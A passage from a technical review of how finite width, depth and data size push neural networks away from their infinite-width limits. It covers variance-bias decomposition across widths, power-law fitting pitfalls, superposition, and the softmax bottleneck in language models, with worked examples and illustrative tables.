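r/(1 + z), where z solves (1 + z) · exp(Λz) = r

A network with 20 hidden layers of width 10,000, trained on 500 examples, has Λ = 20 · 500/10,000 = 1. If r = 4, the equation (1 + z)·exp(z) = 4 gives z = 0.80, and the multiplier is 4/1.80 = 2.2. Infinite-width theory therefore understates the variance of the predictions by more than half. Before training, the same network appears very close to the infinite-width limit, because L/n is only 0.002 and the signal size varies by about 6% between random initializations.

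| Λ | Example with L = 20, n = 10,000 | Multiplier when r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no data | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | S = 50 | 1.25 |
| 1 | S = 500 | 2.22 |
| 10 | S = 5,000 | 3.55 |

The last row stretches the assumption that S is much smaller than n.

A simple argument shows where the product comes from. In an untrained linear network, the logarithm of the overall scale has a variance of about 2L/n. The training data also give an estimate of the right scale, and with S examples the logarithm of that estimate has a variance of about 2/S. Bayesian inference weighs the two by their precision, which gives the data a weight of

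(2L/n) / (2L/n + 2/S) = Λ/(1 + Λ)

The prior of an infinitely wide network fixes its scale exactly, so the data cannot change it. Making the network deeper or narrower widens the range of scales the prior allows, and the data can then change the scale. At Λ = 1 the weight is one half, which predicts a multiplier of √4 = 2, close to the exact 2.2.

In this model, departing from infinite width is an improvement. As Λ grows, the multiplier approaches r, the value that makes the training data most probable. Doubling the depth has the same effect as doubling the data. When L grows in proportion to n, the multiplier reaches r for any dataset, without tuning the initial variance to the task.

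Double descent still occurs in this model, but as a function of S/d, with a peak at S = d that does not move when the width changes. Label noise of variance σ² adds σ²/|1 − S/d| to the test error, which is 10σ² when S is 10% below or above d.

### Results that reach real networks

In both solutions for linear Bayesian networks, finite width changes the spread of the predictions but not their mean, so it can't help the average network find a better function. Once S exceeds d, only one linear function minimizes the training error, so width and depth stop mattering. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images with 3,072 input numbers each, so the linear theory predicts that widening a network trained on it changes nothing, which is wrong for a ResNet. For such a network, Λ is a reason to worry about finite-width effects even when L/n is small, if S is large, but it isn't a formula for the error.

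Li and Sompolinsky used a heuristic argument to extend their method to ReLU networks, and its predictions agreed well with simulations for networks of modest depth that were not too narrow. That work and the 2026 paper *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* both study Bayesian networks. Networks that learn features by gradient descent are harder to analyze when S and n grow together, and in 2023 Bordelon and Pehlevan left that limit to future work.

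The simplest results are the best supported for networks trained in the ordinary way. Bahri and colleagues observed both kinds of scaling in deep networks on standard image datasets, and Atanasov and colleagues saw the effect of feature learning on variance in ResNets. Neither result gives the constants for a new network.

The exponents alone still give some guidance on scaling up. If the data grow in proportion to the number of parameters at fixed depth, S grows as n², so the infinite network's error above its floor falls as n^(−2β) and the finite-width term falls as 1/n. When β is below 0.5, the finite-width term shrinks faster, and larger models become less limited by width even though S/n keeps rising. This assumes that c does not grow with S, which was false in the two-layer example, so the assumption needs checking on the actual task.

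A direct check is to train a few networks with different random starts at several dataset sizes. For E networks trained on the same data, the share of squared test error due to variance over initializations is

E/(E − 1) · (1 − error of the averaged output / average error of one network)

If averaging the predictions of four networks trained from different random initializations reduces the mean squared test error to 0.7 times the average for a single network, variance between initializations accounts for 40% of the single-network error. If this share rises towards one half as the number of training examples, S, grows, the width is becoming too small for the data. A low share is less conclusive, because the calculation does not detect bias caused by narrow width.

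## Measuring the gap by training the same network at several widths

All networks of the same width share the narrow-width bias, so measuring it requires training wider versions of the same network and seeing how far the narrow ones fall short. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) does this for ResNets and transformers in μP, and its design is a good template for other networks.

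### Setting up the runs

The runs should differ only in width. After choosing a parameterization and a base width, the experimenter doubles the width several times while keeping depth, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule the same. A transformer has several widths, so the experimenter must also choose which ones to increase. Vyas and colleagues fixed the number of attention heads and increased the embedding dimension D, the size of each head and the hidden width M = 4D together.

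Every network should receive the same batches in the same order, so that effects of the data aren't mistaken for effects of width. Mistakes in the order have little effect, however. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that, for character-level language models, changing the data order as well as the initial weights raised the disagreement between networks by only about 4%.

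Sharing part of a training run is much worse. Starting several networks from one half-trained checkpoint saves compute, but it removes about 63% of the disagreement between independent runs, according to a curve fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. Sharing only the first tenth of training removes about 31%. Each random start therefore needs its own full run.

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the compute per training step, so four random starts at every narrower width together take only about a third more compute than a single run at the largest width. Vyas and colleagues trained four small transformers at each width on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and a full sweep took about 8 A100 GPU-days.

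### What to compare

Two networks can reach the same loss while making different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues compared outputs on individual test points as well as loss curves. They took the logit of the correct answer, the raw score before conversion to a probability, and computed its root-mean-square difference from the widest network's logit over the test set.

Features must be compared differently, because a hidden unit has no counterpart in a network of another width. The feature kernel Φ, which compares a layer's activations on pairs of test inputs, has the same size at every width. Centred kernel alignment is 1 minus the kernel distance described earlier, computed after subtracting the row and column means from each kernel. It equals 1 when the two centred kernels are proportional. One can also compare histograms of activations over a layer's units, or the attention matrices of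 a transformer whose number of heads stays fixed as its width changes.

Sharpness is worth recording but easy to over-interpret. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in μP and found that sharpness changed in nearly the same way at every width, while the gap between the losses grew during training. This is probably because, as they suggest, training holds the sharpness near the edge of stability, 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Networks trained at the same learning rate can therefore have similar sharpness even if they differ in most other respects.

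### Splitting the gap into variance and bias

On average, the loss of a single network exceeds the infinite-width loss by the variance over initializations plus the narrow-width bias. Averaging the outputs of E networks removes a fraction 1 − 1/E of the variance, which gives the estimates

variance ≈ E/(E − 1) · (mean loss of one network − loss of the averaged output)

narrow-width bias ≈ mean loss of one network − variance − loss_∞

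where loss_∞ is the estimated loss at infinite width. The factor E/(E − 1) is exact for squared error and approximate for cross-entropy, where it works best if the networks' predictions are close. For classifiers and language models, Vyas and colleagues average the logits. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer this to averaging probabilities because the resulting drop in loss then depends only on how much the networks disagree and not on which answer was correct.

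The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume ensembles of four networks and an infinite-width loss of 2.000.

| Width n | Mean loss of one network | Loss of averaged output | Variance | Narrow-width bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.500 | 2.380 | 0.160 | 0.340 |
| 512 | 2.354 | 2.294 | 0.080 | 0.274 |
| 1,024 | 2.250 | 2.220 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| 2,048 | 2.177 | 2.162 | 0.020 | 0.157 |
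| 4,096 | 2.125 | 2.118 | 0.010 | 0.115 |

At width 512, averaging four networks lowers the loss by 0.060. Averaging infinitely many would lower it by 4/3 of that, or 0.080, and the other 0.274 of the gap is bias. In this example, widening the network lowers the loss more than averaging several networks with about the same total number of weights. One network of width 1,024 has a loss of 2.250, compared with 2.294 for the average of four networks of width 512.

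Small ensembles are often enough. Vyas and colleagues found that, for ResNets on ImageNet, ensembles of three, four and five networks had nearly identical curves of loss against width. Averaging three networks still leaves a third of the variance, so this result suggests that the variance was small to begin with.

### Fitting the loss across widths

To estimate the infinite-width loss, fit

loss(n) = C · n^(−β) + loss_∞

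to the mean losses, where n is the width. The curve has three unknowns, so three widths always fit it perfectly and prove nothing. Five is a sensible minimum.

With doubling widths, one can check the fit by hand. Each doubling should lower the loss by 2^β times less than the one before. In the table, the successive drops are 0.146, 0.104, 0.073 and 0.052. Each is about 1.41 times smaller than the last, so β = 0.5. The gap that remains at the largest width is

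remaining gap = last drop / (2^β − 1)

which is 0.052/0.414 = 0.125 here.

A common shortcut is to treat the widest network as the infinite one, which can be badly wrong when β is small. In the example, the gaps measured from the width-4,096 network are 0.375, 0.229, 0.125 and 0.052. Successive pairs give apparent exponents of 0.71, 0.87 and 1.27, although the true exponent is 0.5, and the bias at width 512 is estimated as 0.149 instead of 0.274. The shortcut is safe only when the last doubling of width changes almost nothing and β is not close to zero. If β is 0.25, the gap remaining between the widest network and the infinite one is more than five times the drop from the last doubling.

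Assuming an exponent in advance is just as risky. In the example, assuming β = 1 would give an estimated remaining gap of 0.052, less than half its true size.

Leaving out the constant is the worst mistake. Without it, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the raw losses in the table gives an exponent of about 0.06. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a real case with six of the Pythia language models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data. Dropping the constant from a fit of loss against parameter count changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the fit's mean squared error almost tenfold.

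### ResNets and transformers in μP

Vyas and colleagues ran their main experiments on data used only once in training, or on images heavily augmented in a different way on each pass. CIFAR-5m contains 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The Wikitext-103 transformer had four layers and was trained to fill in masked words, so it was not a GPT-style model.

| Task | Network | Length of training | Width from which loss curves nearly agree |
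|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | ResNet-18 | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | four passes, heavily augmented | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

These widths are within the range that people use in practice. They are judgements from the curves, not sharp thresholds. Vyas and colleagues call a property consistent if its values stay within a small interval beyond some width, but their definition doesn't specify how small the interval must be. For CIFAR-5m, they replaced the ResNet's batch normalization with layer normalization, which works the same way in training and testing, so an unmodified ResNet could need a different width.

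On all three tasks, the logits on test points also moved steadily closer to those of the widest network as width grew, and the differences between successive widths shrank. In a run on CIFAR-5m with a high learning rate and batches of 32 images, even the individual bumps in the loss curve matched across widths early in training.

The features changed during training but remained similar across widths. In the last block of the CIFAR-5m ResNets, the activations were normally distributed before training. Afterwards they had a clearly different distribution, whose shape was almost the same at every width. Feature kernels and attention matrices also converged as width increased. This is good evidence that these networks should be compared with the feature-learning limit rather than the kernel limit.

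On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, each narrow network followed the wide ones up to a certain step and then fell behind. Narrower networks fell behind earlier. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 models trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, though Vyas and colleagues lacked the compute to study these in detail. A width of 4,000 was enough to approximate infinite width for one pass over Wikitext-103, which has roughly 100 million tokens. This is weak evidence that a model of the same width would still be close to the infinite-width limit after trillions of tokens.

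Bias accounted for most of the shortfall. At large widths, single networks and ensembles had similar losses. At small widths, averaging helped, but the bias was much larger than the variance. One wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrower ones. Bias was larger on harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues attribute at least part of the bias to kernels that place more of the target in patterns the network learns slowly. In the fully connected networks that Lee and colleagues compared with their kernels, by contrast, averaging closed nearly the whole gap.

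Vyas and colleagues then fitted the power law with a constant to the training losses after two passes over ImageNet and one over Wikitext-103. Both fits had an R² above 0.99. The exponents differed between the two tasks, and both differed significantly from 1, the value that a first-order expansion in 1/n predicts. Vyas and colleagues conclude that an expansion around the infinite-width limit describes these networks poorly late in training.

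The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve with three free constants fits most smooth, falling sequences. A 1/n law with large higher-order terms can also resemble a different power over a limited range of widths. Still, the best direct evidence is against assuming 1/n scaling for a long training run on a hard task.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) supports the opposing view. It models the loss that language models approach late in training as the sum of a constant, a term proportional to 1/width and a term proportional to 1/depth, and finds a good fit. But it fixes both exponents at 1 in advance, so the good fit shows only that the data are compatible with that value. The paper calls its width and depth results for the Pythia models less conclusive than those for training time. It also fits the loss at which each model levels off, whereas Vyas and colleagues compared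 networks after the same number of steps.

### How fast the gap grows with training

Noci and colleagues directly measured how the gap grows with training time. They treated a convolutional network of width 4,096 as infinite and fitted a power of the training time t to each narrower network's distance from it. The gap in loss grew faster than t^0.6, and the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the NTK grew roughly as t². Doubling the training time therefore multiplied the first gap by at least 1.5 and the second by about 4.

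This gives a rough rule for how much width a longer run needs. If the gap behaves as t^b · n^(−β), where n is the width, then keeping it constant requires

n ∝ t^(b/β)

With b = 0.6, doubling the training time requires 1.5 times the width if β = 1 and 2.3 times if β = 0.5. The rule is only a guide for modest extrapolations, since the measured growth comes from a small network on CIFAR-10 and a gap in loss can't grow without bound.

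The gap changes during training, so a figure such as "3% above the limit" means little without the training step. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that wider networks also train faster, so it is worth plotting the results against training loss as well as steps.

### Repeated data and noisy labels

The results are less clear-cut when networks train on the same images many times. Vyas and colleagues trained ResNets this way on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m until the training loss was close to zero, and compared the losses on a logarithmic scale. Both the variance and the bias came close to zero on test images, but neither disappeared on the training images, even at the largest widths they could try. A gap in training loss can therefore suggest a large finite-width effect even when the networks perform almost identically on new data.

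When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, the networks overfitted, their test error went through double descent during training, and large differences in test performance between widths remained. The variance was much larger than with clean labels. Some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones, which had not happened with fresh data.

Repetition alone does not always have this effect. ResNets trained for 20 passes over CIFAR-10 reached about 95% accuracy and still had nearly the same features at all large widths. But the ImageNet loss curves for ConvNeXt-T networks of different widths, a more modern convolutional design, separated dramatically after about five passes, once the networks began to overfit. Overfitting is probably a better warning sign of this separation than the number of passes.

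Training language models on repeated text can reverse the ranking of wide networks and ensembles, so that ensembles do better. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), ensembles of four models reached validation losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than the corresponding wider or deeper single models, with the same corpus and maximum length of training. Larger models also reached their lowest validation loss sooner, after 6 passes through the corpus for the largest and 21 for the smallest. After 20 passes, the small models would be near their best and the large ones long past it, so a fair comparison on repeated data needs a separate stopping point for each width.

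*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trains models on 200 million tokens of text with strong regularization, fits their validation loss as a power law in the number of parameters, and extrapolates to an infinitely large model. Ensembles of independently trained models approach a lower loss than the extrapolated one. If the extrapolation is right, these finite ensembles have a negative narrow-width bias by the definition above. Some of the advantage may not come from finite size, because an ensemble whose members see the data in different orders also averages away noise that a single infinite network would keep.

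### Parameterization and learning rate

The widths in the table above apply to μP. Vyas and colleagues also trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in both μP and the NTK parameterization, with the two set to match at width 128. As width grew, the μP networks quickly approached a common curve, while the NTK networks were still far from their kernel limit at the same widths.

SP with a fixed learning rate has no stable limit as width grows. When Vyas and colleagues trained the Wikitext-103 transformer this way, the learning rate was too high for the widest networks, and they did not learn. Among the networks that did learn, the outputs still did not change steadily with width. A power law fitted to the losses of networks trained this way would measure how badly the learning rate suits each width.

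Experiments that must use SP should tune the learning rate separately at each width. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) provides a useful example of such a sweep. It trains six-block transformers of width 256, 1,024 and 4,096, with 30 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 1.4 billion tokens with a tuned learning rate. The size of each attention head stays fixed, and the number of heads grows with width. However, three widths are too few to measure a gap because they leave no extra data point to test the fit.

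Even in μP, small tuning errors can distort the estimated exponent. If the learning rate is slightly wrong for the widest network in the illustrative table and raises its loss by 0.03, the last drop shrinks from 0.052 to 0.022. The exponent estimated from the last two drops then jumps from 0.5 to about 1.7, so the gap appears to close much faster than it does. Repeating the narrowest and widest runs at half and twice the learning rate is worth the extra compute to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion from the whole sweep.

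### Vision transformers and larger language models

Few measurements of this kind exist for vision transformers. The most direct is by Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*. They trained two-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-5m with heads of size 4 and increased the number of heads, which increases the embedding dimension D in proportion. They trained each size from ten random initializations and used the averaged output of the widest models to approximate the limit.

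Early in training, the mean squared difference in logits fell in inverse proportion to the number of heads, as it would if variance over initializations were the only cause. After more training, it fell more slowly as heads were added, much as in the ResNets. The detailed comparison covers only a very small model early in training, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't establish a safe width for a full-size vision transformer.

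Other studies tested vision transformers for different purposes. Noci and colleagues included them in their larger experiments mainly to study sharpness and learning-rate transfer. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) varies the number of heads from 4 to 40 on CIFAR-10 and finds that models with more than 20 heads reach almost zero training loss, but networks far from any infinite-width limit can do that too.

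Repetitions at larger scale are also scarce. The closest is a 2026 study by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who compared language models from several public families, including Pythia, and their own character-level models. In some of their ensembles the models differ only in random seed, while others pair models from different generations of the Qwen family. They split the loss above the estimated entropy of the text into a part that averaging removes and a part that the models share. The shared part includes error from limited data and training as well as bias from narrow width.

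In these families, the part that averaging removes fell as P^(−0.08) to P^(−0.20), where P is the number of parameters. The shared part fell faster, as P^(−0.17) to P^(−0.33). Converting these rates to width is crude because depth usually changes along with width in such families. If P grows as n² at fixed depth, where n is the width, the first range becomes n^(−0.16) to n^(−0.40). If depth grows in proportion to width, it becomes n^(−0.24) to n^(−0.60). In both cases, the disagreement between models shrinks much more slowly than the 1/n that theory predicts for variance over initializations.

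With the same data and total parameters, most ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model, in line with the results of Vyas and colleagues. But the difference generally narrowed as the models grew, and the fitted power laws predict that ensembles will eventually have the lower loss. That prediction depends on an uncertain estimate of the text's entropy and on both laws continuing to hold at larger sizes.

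We therefore can't safely assume that the variance is negligible in a large language model just because the model is wide. The slow decline might be due to long training, or to depth and width both varying within these families. Separating these explanations would take a μP sweep that changes only the width, with several random starts at each size.

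## Explaining why narrow networks end with a higher loss

Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the variation caused by random initialization, but a single wide network usually still has a lower loss. Narrow networks must therefore share some disadvantage. They may learn part of the task too slowly, lack room in the embedding to keep features apart, have an output layer too small for the vocabulary, or miss some directions in which the data vary. Several of these can happen at once.

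### Slowly learned directions

Vyas and colleagues explain the narrow-width bias through the NTK. Suppose that every training step uses a large batch of fresh data and a small learning rate. The error e = f − y then moves according to

de(x)/dt = − E_z[Θ(x, z) · e(z)]

where E_z is an average over the data. To describe an ensemble, they replace Θ with its average over random starts, which ignores any correlation between a network's kernel and its error. If this average kernel stays fixed, it has eigenfunctions ψ_k and eigenvalues λ_k that satisfy

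E_z[Θ(x, z) ψ_k(z)] = λ_k ψ_k(x)

Write the target as y(x) = Σ y_k ψ_k(x) and let the output start at zero. Each component of the error then decays separately, as −y_k exp(−λ_k t). The eigenfunctions are orthogonal and have unit size, so the squares add up:

loss(t) = Σ_k y_k² exp(−2λ_k t)

Width can change the speeds λ_k or the shares y_k² of the task that lie along each direction. A hypothetical example with two directions shows the effect of the shares. The fast direction has λ = 1 and the slow one has λ = 0.2 at every width. The wide network has 5% of the task in the slow direction, and the narrow one has 10%.

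| Training time t | Wide loss | Narrow loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.826 | 0.833 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.189 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 2.00 |

The narrow network follows the wide one at first and then falls behind, as the ImageNet and Wikitext-103 networks did.

In this example, a small change in the kernel doubles the slow share by turning the eigenfunctions only 5.5 degrees. The change is an extra entry of −0.078 linking the two directions, and it moves the eigenvalues only to 1.008 and 0.192. An entry of +0.078 would turn the eigenfunctions the other way and cut the slow share to 1.7%. The formula therefore allows narrow networks to be better or worse, and we need measurements to find out which way the eigenfunctions of real kernels turn.

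Vyas and colleagues measured this first in three-layer fully connected networks that learned a quadratic function of five inputs in the lazy regime. The averaged kernels reproduced the ensembles' loss curves. Their eigenvalues hardly varied with width, but in narrower networks more of the target function lay along eigenvectors that the network learns slowly. Strong feature learning could reduce this effect.

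They then computed the average NTK of their trained CIFAR-5m ResNets and calculated how a model with that fixed kernel would learn the labels from scratch. Models with kernels from wider networks learned slightly faster, again because of the shares and not the eigenvalues. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a network's final kernel does not drive its early training and the widths differed least on CIFAR-5m.

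Long training amplifies the effect of small errors in the kernel because the remaining error along each eigenvector decays as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is training time. If finite width lowers one eigenvalue by 1%, the remaining error along that direction is 1% higher than at infinite width when λt = 1 and 22% higher when λt = 20. Late in training, a kernel correction proportional to 1/n can therefore produce a loss gap that appears to scale with a different power of n.

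If finite width slowed every direction by the same factor, stretching the time axis would make the loss curves of different widths coincide. Bordelon and Pehlevan found roughly this in their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In the two-direction example, however, a change in the shares produces a fixed delay of 1.7 time units late in training. The spectral account may therefore not explain every network's bias.

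### Crowded embeddings

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored in a single dimension. If both are rarely active, a decoder with a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Sharing dimensions causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up others that overlap with it.

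Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that interference makes the loss of language models fall as 1/D, where D is the embedding dimension. The argument starts from geometry. Give each of F features a direction of unit length in D dimensions, and let G be the F × F matrix of their inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to F, and at most D of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when D of them equal F/D, which makes it F²/D. This sum also equals the sum of all squared entries of G. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries gives

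mean squared overlap ≥ (F − D) / (D(F − 1))

which is close to 1/D when F is much larger than D. With the 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 3.6%.

To connect overlap with loss, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to compress F sparse features into D numbers and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When one feature is active, every other output receives an unwanted signal proportional to its overlap with that feature. With squared error, these signals produce a loss of order 1/D.

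Weight decay controlled how many features the model stored. With ordinary weight decay, the model stored mainly the most frequent features, and its loss was roughly the total frequency of the features it left out. If the i-th most common feature has frequency i^(−a), this loss falls with the width D as D^(−(a−1)). For a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

Reversing the decay, so that it pushed every feature's vector towards unit length, made the model store all the features with some overlap. With 10,240 features and D from 8 to 1,024, the loss then fell as a power of D, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions, so doubling D roughly halved the loss. When the frequencies were very uneven (a above 1.5), the exponent rose to about 2(a − 1), a rule that Liu and colleagues found by experiment but did not derive.

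They then treated tokens as features and examined the output layers of the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/D. This is weak evidence for the theory, because independent random directions also have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/D.

Loss fell as a power law in width D, with a shared exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 and a separate constant for each model family and dataset. Published fits to DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. These exponents do not measure the effect of width alone, because depth increases with D in these families. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate because the designers balanced depth and width. Interference predicts an exponent of 1, but so does a first-order expansion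 in 1/n, so the measured exponents cannot identify interference as the cause.

Ensembles provide a sharper test of whether random interference between token vectors explains the loss gap between narrow and wide networks. Averaging the logits of E networks with embedding size D is equivalent to using one linear output layer on an embedding of size E·D. If overlaps between token vectors are independent across networks, averaging reduces their variance to 1/(E·D), the same as in a single network that is E times as wide. Any part of the gap caused by random interference at the output should therefore disappear in an ensemble. Vyas and colleagues averaged the logits of their Wikitext-103 transformers, and most of the gap remained.

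This is evidence against random interference at the output being the main cause in those transformers, but other forms of interference could remain after averaging. For example, words with similar uses probably have overlapping vectors in every network. A ReLU inside a network also turns interference of random sign into an error with a nonzero average.

### The output layer

A language model's output layer multiplies the final D-dimensional vector by a matrix W to produce one logit for each of V tokens. With one row per context, the logits form a matrix of rank at most D. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most D + 1. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) concludes that if the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context,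 however good its other layers are.

The effect of limited rank depends on how much of the next-token probability matrix it leaves out. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) counted which tokens follow each four-token context in several text collections and approximated the resulting probability matrix at lower rank. Halving the error took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, and making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000. They also froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on them. Performance worsened noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size.

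The frozen models could not adapt to the smaller output layers, so this experiment may overstate the harm. But Godey and colleagues also found that the loss of ordinarily trained Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rose late in training. By the end, the small models were on average 8% worse than predicted by a scaling law fitted to larger ones. In the smallest models, the final vectors collapsed into a narrow range of directions as the loss rose. This timing suggests a connection but does not prove that the output layer caused the rise.

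Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that an output layer with only two dimensions can give the most likely token in every context its correct probability to any desired precision. A narrow output layer therefore limits what a model can express less than it seems to. They argue that it does more harm during training. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the V logits and W is the output layer's weight matrix, the rest of the network receives only Wᵀg, which omits any part of g perpendicular to the columns of W.

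The perpendicular part measured 95% to 99% of the whole gradient's length in five model families. Because the two parts are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the surviving part 14% to 31% of the original length, not the 1% to 5% that subtraction would give. This agrees with the reported cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3.

Godey and Artzi measured the effect on training by training eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same six-layer transformer with D = 4,096, but the rank of the output layer ranged from 32 to 4,096. Each increase in rank lowered the loss. The full-rank model matched the final loss of the rank-32 model after only 700 million tokens, about one sixteenth of the 11 billion. Because the transformer was the same in every model, this is strong evidence that the output layer can limit a language model. The experiment does not separate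 the effect of the weaker gradient from the effect of the smaller set of distributions that a low-rank layer can express.

In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) separated the effect of a lower-rank gradient from the full effect of a lower-rank output layer, using a model with D = 96 and 2.26 million parameters. Halving the rank of the gradient while computing the logits normally raised the validation loss by 0.059. Halving the rank of the output layer itself raised it by 0.180, so the gradient accounted for about a third of the increase in this small model.

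Murugan also points out that the part of the gradient that never reaches the transformer still trains W. Removing that part from W's update in a smaller model raised the loss by 0.63. Adding thousands of output classes that were never the right answer made the perpendicular space much larger but did no harm. These experiments cast doubt on whether the length of the lost gradient measures lost information, but they do not establish what happens in a model a thousand times larger.

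Neither study has found a good remedy for the gradient. Three remedies that Godey and Artzi tried slowed training, and none of Murugan's extra feedback routes reliably outperformed well-tuned backpropagation. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second pathway for both predictions and gradients, so any benefit from it would not show whether the predictions or the gradients had been the problem.

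### Models with several limits at once

Researchers can use solvable models to compare width with other limits on the loss. Most earlier models have one or two layers and represent width as a random projection of the data's features onto n dimensions. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) adds depth. Its transformer reads a prompt containing m examples of an unknown linear function and must apply the function to a new input. It uses attention without a softmax and learns to carry out L steps of gradient descent on these examples, one per layer.

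The network sees the input only through a fixed projection of rank n. Suppose that the k-th strongest direction in the data has variance k^(−ν) and that the part of the target outside the k strongest directions is of order k^(−νβ). If these directions also rotate randomly from prompt to prompt, the loss is approximately

c_t t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_n n^(−νβ) + c_L L^(−β) + c_m m^(−νβ)

where t is the pretraining time and the c's are constants. Each power law holds exactly in the limit where the other three resources are unlimited.

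The exponents for width and depth both follow from the number of directions the model can fit. A projection of rank n captures roughly the n strongest directions, which leaves an error of n^(−νβ). L steps of gradient descent can fit directions with variance above about 1/L. There are about L^(1/ν) of these, and substituting that number for n gives an error of L^(−β).

With ν = 1.5 and β = 0.5, doubling the width multiplies the width term of the loss by 0.59, doubling the depth multiplies the depth term by 0.71, and doubling the training time multiplies the training-time term by 0.87. Once another term dominates, widening the network barely reduces the loss. In a width sweep with fixed depth and training time, the fitted loss_∞ includes the errors due to finite depth and training time, so a model with a small remaining gap to loss_∞ may still be well above the best possible loss.

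The exponents also depend on the task, which fits the measurements of Vyas and colleagues better than a universal 1/n law does. In *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, Li asks whether scaling laws are simply rates of convergence to a limit in which width, depth, data and training time all grow. When a differential equation is solved numerically in n steps, the error can fall as a power of 1/n that depends on how smooth the equation is, so an exponent below 1 is compatible with convergence.

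The in-context model still differs greatly from a GPT-style network, partly because its projection never trains, whereas a real embedding can learn which directions to keep. The time exponent also depends on how the attention matrices are trained. For β = 0.5, it rose from 0.20 to 0.56 when Bordelon and colleagues trained them separately, although the depth exponent stayed the same. Their experiments with softmax attention and the Adam optimizer confirmed that depth helps but did not test the width law.

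### Experiments that separate the causes

The explanations based on the kernel, interference and the output layer predict different results for three changes to a width sweep.

| Change | Slow kernel directions | Random interference between token vectors | Output layer of too low rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the logits of several networks | gap mostly remains | gap shrinks as if the networks were wider | gap remains if all the networks make the same compromise |
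| Use fewer output classes than dimensions | gap remains | gap disappears | gap disappears |
| Change how unevenly features occur in the data | exponent can change | exponent stays near 1 over a wide range | exponent can change |

Bordelon and Pehlevan found that ensembles of narrow convolutional networks trained more slowly on CIFAR-10 than ensembles of wide ones. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a crowded output layer cannot explain that result. Slow kernel directions or interference in earlier layers are more likely causes in image networks.

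In language models, the output layer probably also contributes. A mixture of several softmaxes can raise the rank of the log-probabilities without changing D, but the gradient must still pass through D dimensions. If a narrow model with such an output layer matched a wider one, the original layer's limited rank would be the likely cause of the gap. Otherwise, the gradient or the rest of the network would be the more likely cause.

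## Combining depth, hidden width, embedding dimension and attention heads

Width sweeps usually increase a transformer's embedding dimension D, hidden width M and number of attention heads together, and most of the formulas so far treat them as a single width n. But these three quantities affect the distance from the infinite limit differently. Increasing M brings a residual network closer to the limit, while increasing D alone can move it further away.

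### Why narrow blocks can add up to a wide network

In a plain network each layer replaces the signal, so random errors multiply and grow with L/n. A residual network with small enough branches does the opposite. Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studies networks of the form

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (1/(LM)) Σⱼ v_{jℓ} φ(u_{jℓ}·h_{ℓ−1}/D)

where h_ℓ is the embedding vector after block ℓ. Each of the M units in a block reads the vector through its input weights u and writes back along its output weights v. All the weights start as independent random numbers.

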